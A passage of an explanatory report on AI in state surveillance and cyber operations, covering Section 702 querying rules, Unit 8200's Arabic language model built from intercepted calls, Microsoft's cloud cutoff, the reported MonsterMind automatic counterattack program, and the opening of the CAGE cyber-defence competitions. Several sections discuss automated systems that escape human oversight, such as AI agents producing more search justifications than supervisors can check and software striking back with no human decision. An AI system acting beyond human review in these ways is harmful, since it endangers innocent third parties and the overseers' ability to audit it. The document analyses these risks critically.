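The Texas Law Review note agrees with the court and proposes a general rule called "human observability". Under this rule, legal scrutiny should increase when a system makes private information observable outside the system. Displaying a list of names on a screen would therefore warrant more scrutiny than building an internal index. A no-fly listing would too, because its effects are visible even if no official looked at the data. The rule is practical because a court can check a system's output without understanding how the system works. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work on digital searches the note builds on, was less confident and left AI-based queries out of his analysis.

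The test is weaker at checking how people are selected. If a model processes 200,000 messages and outputs 20 names, the decisive step is choosing those 20, which the test does not examine. Examining the output could show whether the agency was allowed to see Reed's name, but not whether the model picked her because of her emails or because her surname resembles a smuggler's.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* also concludes that humans will have to keep running the queries, because analysts must give a factual reason before they search and current AI probably could not do so without first looking at the protected data. This seems too optimistic, since an AI agent with a case file could write a plausible justification before it accessed the database. A person would still have to check whether each justification was sound, and an agent could produce far more of them than a supervisor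 could read.

Volume is also central to Patel's argument in Just Security that language models weaken the rules without formally breaking them. The five-year limit on keeping data worked partly because analysts could review only so much of it. A model can generate reasons to keep millions of messages, and an official who has to approve them all is unlikely to examine each one. An analyst who wants to know the name masked as "USP1" must file a request, which leaves a record, but a model reading several reports together may work out the identity from context. For querying, Patel gives the example of a model that is asked who is organising a protest and finds somebody who never used the word "protest".

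Patel is describing what models could do, since any analysis the court has made of AI remains classified. Her point about querying is the best supported, because these search tools are designed to match on meaning. Her points about retention and masking depend on how an agency sets up its system. Software could log every message a model opens and every name it produces, a fuller record than any agency keeps of what its analysts read. Patel wants Congress to require agencies to disclose how their models perform and to show that the limits on retention, masking and querying still work when models are in use.

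The government argues that automated processing is faster and reduces the number of private messages that people read. If a keyword search for a dealer's shipment returns 5,000 emails, an analyst may have to read his emails to his dentist and his daughter. If better sorting puts the 50 relevant emails first, the analyst can leave the rest unread. The court accepted an argument of this kind in 2023. But neither the NSA nor the CIA has published figures on how much time its tool saves or how many messages people no longer have to read, and analysts may use the time they save to run more searches.

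The evidence for the value of Section 702 as a whole is better. Almost two-thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefings in 2025 contained information from it, according to a PCLOB staff report summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). The staff also learned of threats to lives and infrastructure that agencies had stopped with the help of searches of the collected data for information about Americans. These successes support keeping the programme and the ability to search its data, but they do not show that automated sorting contributed.

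### The Hasbajrami case and the question of a warrant

In 2011 the authorities arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident, at a New York airport and charged him with attempting to support a terrorist group. He pleaded guilty. The government did not reveal that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance until he was serving his sentence (Common Dreams, *Boosting Reform Calls, Judge Finds FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches Unconstitutional*).

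On appeal in 2019, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled that collecting such messages was lawful, but that searching them for information about an American was a separate step that had to be reasonable in its own right under the Fourth Amendment. The judges compared this to searching a mobile phone, which police generally need a warrant to do even after lawfully seizing the phone. They were also troubled by the size of the database and the time between collection and search. They sent the case back to the lower court, where Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled in December 2024 that warrantless searches under Section 702 had violated the Fourth Amendment.

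The surveillance court takes the opposite view. In its April 2024 opinion, it held that a query is not a separate constitutional event and judged the programme as a whole. Before anyone runs a search, targeting rules limit the database to the communications of foreigners of intelligence interest and the people in contact with them, and minimisation rules remove some of what is irrelevant. The court concluded that searching what remains is reasonable without a warrant. The court that hears its appeals has not settled the question.

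The disagreement is over whether judges should assess each search or the system that surrounds it. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* sides with the surveillance court because a phone can contain a record of somebody's whole life, while Section 702 data holds only their communications with foreign targets. That distinction fits Reed, who wrote to the dealer about machine parts, but it is less true of an American whose husband or business partner is a target, because the database may hold years of their private correspondence.

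Whether each search for an American needs a warrant matters even more for AI agents than for analysts, because an agent could run hundreds of searches to answer a single question. If each search does need one, an agency could not let an agent run such searches freely. If judges look only at the system as a whole, the agency would mainly have to persuade the surveillance court that its procedures were adequate.

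### Search filters that escaped the count

The FBI's most serious recent problem with uncounted searches involved a drop-down menu that let agents narrow a query's results to messages involving particular people, some of them Americans. At first the FBI did not treat this as a new query, so agents recorded no reason, sought no approval and left nothing for auditors to check. Justice Department overseers learned of the tool in August 2024, and the court described it in a March 2025 opinion, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). The department later accepted that narrowing results this way should count as a separate query.

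The court returned to filters in an opinion of 17 March 2026. The opinion is still secret, so this account relies on press reports and senators. The New York Times reported that the court had ordered the agencies to rebuild their filters, because narrowing results to one American's messages amounted to a search for that person. Wired reported that the filters had let analysts access Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law has required since 2024. Both reports are described in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The court still approved another year of collection. The Justice Department has reportedly appealed, and no outcome is public.

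Accounts differ on whether the FBI restored its old tool. Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, which draws on Wired, reports that the FBI switched off its "participants filter" in March 2025 and restored it after changes approved by the Justice Department. The Brennan Center, citing The New York Times and The Washington Post, instead describes a second, similar tool and says the NSA and CIA reportedly also used such tools.

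The government had until 13 September 2026 to publish the opinion or an unclassified summary of its legal conclusions. It had published neither by 27 October, the day after Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff wrote to demand the opinion's release. EPIC, a privacy group, has sued ODNI to obtain it. The administration has meanwhile cited the FBI's compliance record as a reason to renew the law. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that more than 99% of the bureau's queries were compliant. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) contrasts this claim with the unpublished ruling.

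Other official compliance figures are nearly as high. The PCLOB's staff put compliance at 98.5% and found that FBI searches for Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. If that rate applied to all 7,400, about 110 searches would have broken the rules. But auditors can assess only the searches that agents record. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, says the true total for 2024 is unknown and "likely unknowable". The Justice Department's inspector general put compliance at 98.6% but would not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past".

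The ruling concerned a drop-down menu, not AI, but it could affect AI tools more than the two opinions on processing did. People use a chatbot by asking a broad question and then narrowing it. If narrowing the results to one American is a new search, every follow-up question about Reed needs its own reason and record, and at the FBI its own approval. If the government wins its appeal, one justified question could be followed by many more about her that nobody audits.

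### The law lapses

Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, and in 2026 Congress could not agree on terms. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to extend it to April 2029, with monthly reviews of FBI searches for Americans and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. A short extension the next day moved the deadline to 12 June. On 5 June the Senate refused, by 52 votes to 47, to take up the House bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. On 11 June the House voted 218 to 198 against another short extension. Democrats opposed it because President Trump had made Bill Pulte, a housing official, acting director of national intelligence. The law lapsed at the end of 12 June, though The Bulwark wrongly gave the date as 14 June.

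Collection continued after the lapse. According to WBJB's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), the court's approval of March 2026 remains valid until 17 March 2027, and companies that refuse to hand over messages risk fines of $250,000 a day. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told the station that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk" but that Congress was irresponsible to accept any avoidable risk. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center expected the court to deal quickly with any company that resisted. The evidence so far supports the calmer predictions. In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, but he still wanted a prompt renewal in case companies began to refuse.

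The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the Section 702 database for Americans. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, opposes waiting for the new Congress, in which his own party will control both chambers. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) reports that he told Republicans to renew the law before January because a later version would be "very different". He has called Section 702 the country's "most rigorously overseen" surveillance programme. More than two dozen advocacy groups want Congress to wait. They argued in a letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, that AI makes reform more urgent because it lets the government analyse Americans' data cheaply and on a large scale.

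A warrant requirement would not necessarily cover the AI uses that worry them. The best-known proposals apply to queries for Americans' information, so what they cover would depend on what counts as such a query. If a rule took effect only when somebody entered an American's name, it would protect Reed when an analyst typed his name but not when a model suggested it.

Supporters of an early renewal have looked for a larger bill to attach it to. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to use the annual defence bill. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the renewal could pass in 2026 only if it was attached to another bill. His colleague Dick Durbin doubted that even this would work, and Trump has said he will oppose renewal unless his elections bill passes with it. By late November Congress had not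 renewed the law.

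## Unit 8200's language model trained on Palestinian communications

At a 2024 conference in Tel Aviv, Israeli intelligence officer Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff described a language model project that he said he led. His team, he said, had tried to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic". The lecture drew little attention until March 2025, when *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that Unit 8200 was building a large language model from intercepted conversations. The Guardian carried out the investigation with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. Nothing public confirms that American agencies run language models on Section 702 messages.

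Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. Sources said its main benefit would be to process large amounts of surveillance material quickly and answer questions about particular people. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether it had entered service. The army declined to answer specific questions, saying only that it used technological tools through "a rigorous process led by professionals" to ensure accuracy.

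The model's existence is therefore well supported, but claims about its performance and use are not. The model is separate from Lavender and the Gospel, which the Israeli army reportedly used to select people and buildings as targets in Gaza.

### Why the unit built its own model

The army set up a team to explore the technology after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Sayedoff recalled hoping that AI agents would read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and predict "who the next terrorist will be". OpenAI refused to let the unit install its model on an internal system cut off from other networks. Sayedoff said existing models also handled only standard Arabic, the language of news and official letters, but the unit needed a model that understood spoken dialects.

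Standard Arabic and spoken Palestinian Arabic differ in everyday words and grammar. "I want" is *urid* in standard Arabic and *biddi* in Palestinian speech, where adding one consonant gives *biddish*, "I don't want". Commercial models learn largely from the internet, which has very few transcripts of private phone calls. Unit 8200 had millions of such calls. One source said the unit had trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. Spoken at 150 words a minute, that many words would take about 11 million hours. The Jerusalem Post reported that the material included text messages and that the unit also wanted the model to understand Lebanese dialects.

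After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Unit 8200 drew on industry expertise to build the model by recruiting reservists who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project during reserve duty. Google said its employees' reserve duty was not connected to the company.

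Most of the reported harm involves smaller language models that were already in use. They transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and sort them. One looks for words that suggest "troublemaking". Army commanders in the West Bank can now read intercepts without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's linguists, and use them to pick people to arrest. One source said that sometimes a division commander simply "wants 100 arrests per month".

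### Calls from people nobody suspected

A security source gave the example of someone phoning to say he is waiting outside the school. An eavesdropper would ignore the call, but the source called it "gold" for training because it shows how people talk. The rules for Section 702 require American agencies to delete irrelevant information about Americans, but training a model on intercepts creates a reason to keep such information.

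Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next word in a text. A single call usually has little effect on those numbers, but models can memorise passages, especially ones that recur, and reproduce them later. If the unit decided that it should never have recorded someone's calls, it could delete the audio, but the only certain way to remove that person's data from the model would be to train it again without those calls. Removing names and phone numbers before training would reduce the risk of exposure, but the unit has not said whether it did this.

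A Palestinian whose conversations were used to train the model has helped build a tool for watching her neighbours, even if the model never reveals what she said. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that Unit 8200 was using personal information from people "not suspected of any crime" to train a tool that could later help establish suspicion. An intelligence source said that with such tools he could track human rights activists and monitor Palestinian construction in the West Bank.

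### How a harmless call becomes evidence

Suppose a man phones his cousin and says, "I'm outside the school. I don't want to go to the checkpoint alone." If speech recognition misses the last consonant of *biddish* ("I don't want"), the transcript reads, "I want to go to the checkpoint alone," which makes a request for company look like preparation for an attack.

The usual measure of transcription quality would barely register the mistake:

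**Word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N**

S is the number of words the software replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words spoken. One error in every ten words gives a word error rate of 10%, whether the software drops "don't" or mishears "well". An agency therefore can't tell from this rate alone how often its transcripts preserve the speaker's meaning.

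Mistranslation can do the same damage even when the transcript is perfect. In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with an Arabic greeting meaning "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The bulldozer probably made the translation more believable, since attackers had used bulldozers before. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police released him after several hours. Machine translation has improved greatly since 2017, but a commander who reads only Hebrew, like those officers, still cannot check a translation against the Arabic original.

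Language models can also invent details. Goshen warned that their answers often make "no sense", but plausible errors are harder to spot than nonsense. For example, a summary could state that the cousins agreed to meet at eight when neither mentioned a time.

An unsupported inference is the hardest error to catch, because every word in the transcript may be right. Palestinians use *shahid*, "martyr", for civilians killed in air strikes as well as for fighters, so mourning a martyr is not evidence of belonging to an armed group. Summaries also tend to drop qualifications. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. In 26% to 73% of cases, three of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals supported, even when told to be accurate. These were scientific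 texts and the models are now old, so the percentages don't apply to intercepted calls. But the same error in a summary of a call would turn "he might come" into "he is coming".

A wrong summary can then enter a person's file and turn up in later searches. Several sources told +972 Magazine that in the West Bank a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which is imprisonment without charge or trial for renewable terms of six months. The evidence is not disclosed, so the detainee may never get to correct an error such as the missing "don't".

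Israeli intelligence sources were nevertheless more worried about the number of arrests the tools made possible in the West Bank than about the tools' accuracy. When an army records nearly everyone and needs little evidence to detain them, a more accurate model mainly helps it find true information to use against more people.

### What analytic standards ask for

American agencies have written rules for the quality of analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203, in its 2015 version, sets nine standards for analysts' reports. It does not bind Israel, and it governs finished analysis, not raw translations, but it is a useful test of what a model's summary lacks. These five standards cause the most trouble:

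| What the directive asks for | How a model's summary can fail | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | It omits that the line was bad or the dialect rare | Link each sentence to the recording and mark doubtful words |
| Explain uncertainty | It uses "likely" without any tested probability behind the word | Check its estimates against cases with known outcomes |
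| Separate evidence from judgement | "They arranged an attack" mixes what the men said with a guess about why | Quote the words and state the inference separately |
| Consider alternatives | It offers one reading of an ambiguous call | Require the most plausible innocent explanation |
| Explain changes in judgement | It answers the same question differently on another day | Keep earlier answers and account for the difference |

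The directive defines "likely" as a chance of 55% to 80%. A model can easily learn to use the word, but its estimates meet the standard only if somebody has checked how often they are right. Another of the nine standards requires clear and logical argument, which current models produce easily. That makes failures to meet the other standards harder to notice, because a busy reader tends to mistake a well-argued report for a well-sourced one.

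An agency could build most of the remedies in the last column into its software, but they would still depend on the recording being available and on an Arabic speaker opening it in the cases that matter.

### The recordings on Microsoft's servers

On 6 August 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* relies on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked Microsoft documents. The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, while Azure let it store those of millions of people. Several sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". If the average call lasted two minutes, that would be about 33,000 hours of speech every hour, more than any staff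 could listen to.

The size of the archive is uncertain. The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but the journalists could not tell how much belonged to Unit 8200. Reporter.gr's *Η Microsoft διέκοψε την πρόσβαση του Ισραήλ σε υπηρεσίες cloud* later reported up to 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls. None of these accounts shows that the unit trained its language model on this archive or ran it on Azure.

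Three intelligence sources said that the unit had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza and that the archive often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several insisted that it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest somebody without a good enough reason, it would "find the excuse" in the archive. All spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check their claims about prevented attacks or arrests. After publication, the army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

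In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees and reviewing documents, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people or had broken its terms of service. Fortune noted that the company did not name the outside firm that had helped or release the report. After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the army's denial. Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

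### Microsoft as an overseer

Neither review covered what the unit had stored. The second relied on Microsoft's own accounts, emails and internal documents, because the company does not open customers' files in such investigations. Smith said this was out of respect for customers' privacy. The customer here was a surveillance unit, so the rule protected its privacy but not that of the people it had recorded. Yet if a cloud company read customers' files whenever it suspected misuse, it would also endanger the privacy of hospitals, lawyers and newspapers.

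Microsoft had plenty of clues even without opening the unit's files. Its engineers were in daily contact with the unit, which had told the company that it intended to move up to 70% of its data, including secret material, to Azure. An intelligence source said that managers at the Israeli subsidiary knew the unit was running out of space for audio. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* says the first review failed partly because "those who knew most told the least". In August, Microsoft maintained that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and had worked with the unit on cybersecurity. It had a financial motive not to look closely, since the partnership was worth hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to internal documents from 2023.

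Microsoft acted after leaks, employee protests and pressure from investors. Smith thanked The Guardian for information that the company could not have obtained itself. Microsoft could then withdraw services without a court order or a new law, which no outside critic could do. Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance limits tested whether a supplier could use the same kind of power against its own government.

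Unit 8200 had seven weeks between the article and the cutoff. The data appeared to leave the Netherlands soon after publication, and sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Microsoft's withdrawal ended part of its involvement, but no public evidence shows that it reduced the surveillance.

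Amazon would have less power to do the same, because the contract it and Google share with Israel reportedly bars them from restricting the military's access on their own initiative, even if the military breaks their terms of service. The New Arab's *Israel uploaded 3.5m images of Palestinians to Amazon facial recognition system* describes this clause in an account of documents leaked to The Guardian, which concern photographs rather than phone calls. Amazon replied that it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud.

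Microsoft has since changed its procedures. The head of its Israeli subsidiary left in May 2026 after an investigation. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that the investigation examined whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the military's use of Microsoft's systems. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June, Microsoft left the findings unchanged and promised closer checks before national security contracts and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. These steps should make it harder for a local office to withhold information from headquarters, but they do not let Microsoft see what a customer stores. The company still supplies the ministry with AI services, including translation.

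Oversight by a regulator would depend less on the company's goodwill. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission about the stored calls, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

The cutoff has also affected a criminal case in the United States. Prosecutors in Louisiana accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi of joining the attack of 7 October 2023, and their evidence includes intercepted calls in which he allegedly tells an associate to "get ready" because the borders are open. Tress's *Gaza terrorists heard joking during Oct. 7 attack* reported in September 2026 that prosecutors had filed English translations of the Arabic. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, gave the FBI six recordings but said that Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the originals since September 2025, because Microsoft had blocked the cloud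 services that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to stop authentication of the copies, and the court had not ruled by mid-October, according to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*. Neither side can currently compare the copies with the originals, though this does not prove that the copies are unreliable.

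## MonsterMind and automatic counterattack

MonsterMind, an NSA program for stopping cyberattacks, would reportedly have acted without waiting for a human decision, whereas Israeli commanders decided what to do with the output of Unit 8200's language software. Edward Snowden, who leaked the SKYNET slides, described MonsterMind to the journalist James Bamford for an August 2014 article in Wired. The software would watch internet traffic for the start of a foreign cyberattack and block it before it entered the United States. It would then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement", according to a passage that the security specialist Bruce Schneier quoted in *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014).

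### What is known about the program

The public evidence for MonsterMind is Snowden's account. SecurityWeek carried a report that a leaked document showed the NSA developing the tool, but the only support it gave was that Wired had reviewed some of the leaked documents and interviewed Snowden. That does not establish that any document described MonsterMind. Nobody appears to have published such a document, and the US government does not appear to have confirmed that the program existed. Snowden had worked inside the NSA's systems, so his account deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot check it.

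Accounts also differ on how far the work had got. Techdirt's *Snowden* (2014) reported that the NSA was building the system, while the Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* called it a plan. Neither reported that it had ever run. "Fire back" could have meant anything from cutting a connection to wiping a server.

Programs that detect and block attacks had existed for decades, as the passage Schneier quoted acknowledged. The new part was the automatic reply.

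### Working out where an attack came from

To block an attack, software only has to recognise hostile traffic. It can compare the traffic with code and addresses from earlier attacks, or look for unusual patterns, such as thousands of machines contacting one server at once. To counterattack, it must also decide whom to target, which it can't reliably tell from the traffic.

Data crosses the internet in packets, each carrying the address of the machine that supposedly sent it. An attacker can forge this address, which is called spoofing. Spoofing works for floods of unwanted traffic because the attacker doesn't need a reply. Breaking into a computer usually takes a two-way exchange, and replies sent to a forged address wouldn't reach the attacker. Attackers therefore work through machines they have taken over, often several in different countries. The packets then carry the real address of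 another victim's machine.

Snowden raised both problems. In an example quoted by IT World Canada, someone in China makes an attack appear to come from Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital".

Investigators often identify attackers, but they use evidence from outside the attack's network traffic, such as payments, intercepted conversations and careless mistakes, which can take months to gather. Software that has to respond in seconds has little more than a network address and similarities to past attacks, and a careful attacker can fake both.

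Even a very accurate system would make mistakes if it acted often. With a hypothetical accuracy of 99%, 1,000 automatic counterattacks would hit about ten machines belonging to innocent owners. An attacker who learned how the software reacted could also cause a mistake on purpose, by attacking the United States through a machine they wanted it to destroy.

### An attack through a hospital

Suppose attackers in one country take over a booking server at a hospital in a second country. They use it to break into the computer that orders fuel for an American air base. The base's sensors record the hospital's network address.

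If the base blocks the hospital's address, the attack stops until the attackers switch to another machine, which may take minutes. The base and the hospital cannot exchange data until somebody lifts the block. MonsterMind would reportedly have blocked such traffic from entering the United States, so it could have prevented the hospital from sending patients' scans to any doctor there.

The base could instead isolate its own fuel computer, which works even if the attackers are already inside and nobody knows who they are. But the base then has to order fuel by telephone until staff reconnect the computer, and the attackers may have wanted to disrupt its fuel supply.

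If the software strikes back, it disables the booking server. The hospital loses its appointments, and perhaps its patient records if the server shares a network with the wards. The attackers lose one relay, and the strike may also erase logs that could have led investigators to them. The second country now has evidence of an American attack on a hospital. If it had a similar program, its software could counterattack before officials in either country knew about the original break-in. An exchange like this could start a war by accident, a danger the Christian Science Monitor reported.

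| Where the action takes effect | Example | Who suffers from a mistake | Can the defenders undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defender's own network | Block the hospital's address or disconnect the fuel computer | Mainly the base | Usually, and quickly |
| Neutral infrastructure | Disable the hospital's server | Patients in a country that attacked nobody | No, the hospital has to repair it |
| The attacker's system | Disable the computer the attackers work from | Whoever really owns that computer | Often not |

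Defenders can also ask the hospital, or its country's cyber agency, to clean the server. This is slower, but it harms nobody and preserves the logs.

The US military uses similar categories. A Department of Defense instruction, *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), calls the areas that the United States and its partners protect "blue space". "Red space" is whatever an adversary owns or controls, and "gray space" is nearly everything else. The hospital's server is in gray space until the attackers hijack it. They then control it, so a literal reading of the definition could put it in red space.

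### Inspecting everyone's traffic

Snowden also objected on privacy grounds. A system that catches attacks entering the country has to examine incoming data, most of which is innocent. He argued that analysing all traffic flows meant "intercepting all traffic flows", which violated the Fourth Amendment because the NSA would be seizing private communications without a warrant. No public court ruling has tested that claim. The surveillance court's 2023 decision on automated processing concerned messages agencies had already collected under Section 702, so it does not settle whether they may copy everything that crosses the border.

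How much the software intrudes on private communications depends on what it examines. It can detect a flood of traffic from metadata alone, but it has to open an email attachment to find malicious code inside. Most web traffic is now encrypted, which hides its content from software scanning it in transit and makes the scanning both less intrusive and less useful.

A government could avoid most of the problem by inspecting only traffic that reaches its own networks, where it can decrypt messages and tell staff that it monitors them. The government would then get less warning of an attack, and private companies would have to protect themselves.

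### The case for speed

Malicious software spreads faster than people can confer. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. Human intruders are slower, but they can also spread through a network before officials have time to meet.

American military doctrine in general has moved towards faster automation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes targeting guidance approved in April 2026, which predicts that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The guidance is about targeting as a whole, not cyber operations, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

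Speed is a good reason to automate blocking and isolation, because they limit the damage immediately and people can reverse them. It is a much weaker reason to automate retaliation, because once the attack is blocked, a counterattack a week later can deter the attackers as well as one within a second, and by then investigators may know who they are. A military can therefore let software act inside its own network, as the US Army intends with its AI agents, and leave any counterattack to people.

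Blocking does not always stop an attack. A flood of traffic from 100,000 hijacked machines can fill a base's internet connection before the base's own filters can discard any of it, and disabling the server that commands those machines might end the flood. But internet providers can usually filter such floods before they reach the base, and the command server may belong to another victim. If a server had to be disabled immediately, people could investigate it and approve it as a target beforehand, leaving the software to decide only when to act. They would have to keep checking the server, because the attackers might abandon it and its owner might rent it to someone else.

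### What international law allows

The main rules come from customary international law, and the United Nations' International Law Commission set them out in 2001 in its articles on state responsibility. A state normally needs no special justification to block traffic or disconnect its own machines. Disabling a computer in another country without such a justification may be unlawful, although governments disagree about when it is.

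Legal attribution means deciding whether a state is responsible for an act. A state is responsible for what its army and intelligence agencies do, and for what private hackers do on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is not responsible merely because an attack passed through a server on its territory. If the hospital's government knew about the hijacked server and did nothing, it might have broken a separate duty not to let others use its territory to harm other states. How far that duty applies online is disputed.

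A **countermeasure** is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law or repair the harm. It has to meet several conditions:

- The target must be the state responsible for the original wrong.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It must not involve the use of force.
- The injured state must normally demand first that the other state comply, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

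Countermeasures may not lawfully be used as punishment, so retaliating after the block has already stopped an attack would be hard to justify. Under the Commission's commentary, the responding state also bears the risk of error. If it is wrong about who broke the law, its countermeasure is unlawful.

Striking the hospital's server would fail the first condition, because the hospital's country did nothing wrong. A state can plead necessity for harming an innocent country only if it had no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and here the base could have unplugged its fuel computer. Self-defence permits force only against an armed attack, and a break-in at a fuel-ordering system would rarely be serious enough to count as one.

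Software can measure the volume of incoming traffic, but it usually cannot tell from that traffic whether a government ordered the attack, and the legality of a countermeasure depends on that.

### The gap in American rules

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A program that counterattacks by itself fits that description, but the first exclusion the directive lists is "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The previous version also exempted cyber weapons, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

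Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The directive requires none of this for cyber programs, though they are still subject to the law of war and to largely classified rules on who may approve cyber operations.

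Deleting the exclusion would not ban automatic counterattack. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but CSIS noted that it does not require a human in the loop. It also exempts some weapons from the senior review, including those that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. A lawyer could argue that this exemption covers switching off a server, because a server is equipment and nobody dies, though switching off a hospital's server might kill patients.

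The July 2026 instruction on testing fills part of the gap. It covers code that uses decision logic, including AI, to cause an attack effect. Testers must consider the harm the code could do to systems other than its target, and whether someone else could take it over and use it. Both checks would matter for a program like MonsterMind. Commanders can waive some but not all of the tests in an emergency, and testers must complete the skipped ones later.

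The instruction does not require a person to approve each strike. It lists "attribution" among the things to test, meaning whether others could trace the tool to its makers, not whether the tool has identified the right attacker. It also does not affect the NSA's authority to test its own signals intelligence tools, and it generally excludes work done under intelligence law, so an NSA program might not be covered at all.

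The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No revised text appears to have become public since, so the exclusion apparently still stands, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists it as current policy. Outsiders may not learn much from the new version. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the existing directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

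CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revised policy should treat software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If the department accepted this but kept the cyber exclusion, the directive would cover software that chose a building for a missile to hit but not software that chose a hospital's server to disable.

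## Government competitions that tested automated cyber defenders

Software that acts only inside its own network avoids MonsterMind's danger to outsiders, but it can still shut down the wrong machine. Defence researchers from the "Five Eyes" intelligence allies (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) have run public competitions to test how well such software chooses its actions. Their joint body, The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), has released four CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges since August 2021, in which entrants submit a program to defend a simulated network. *Call for Submissions* (2022), the Australian Defence Science and Technology Group's announcement of CAGE 2, said the field needed more research before autonomous cyber operations could "become an operational capability".

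Most entrants used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Errors made early in training would damage a working network, so the entrants trained their defenders in a simulator called CybORG.

### The network in CAGE 2

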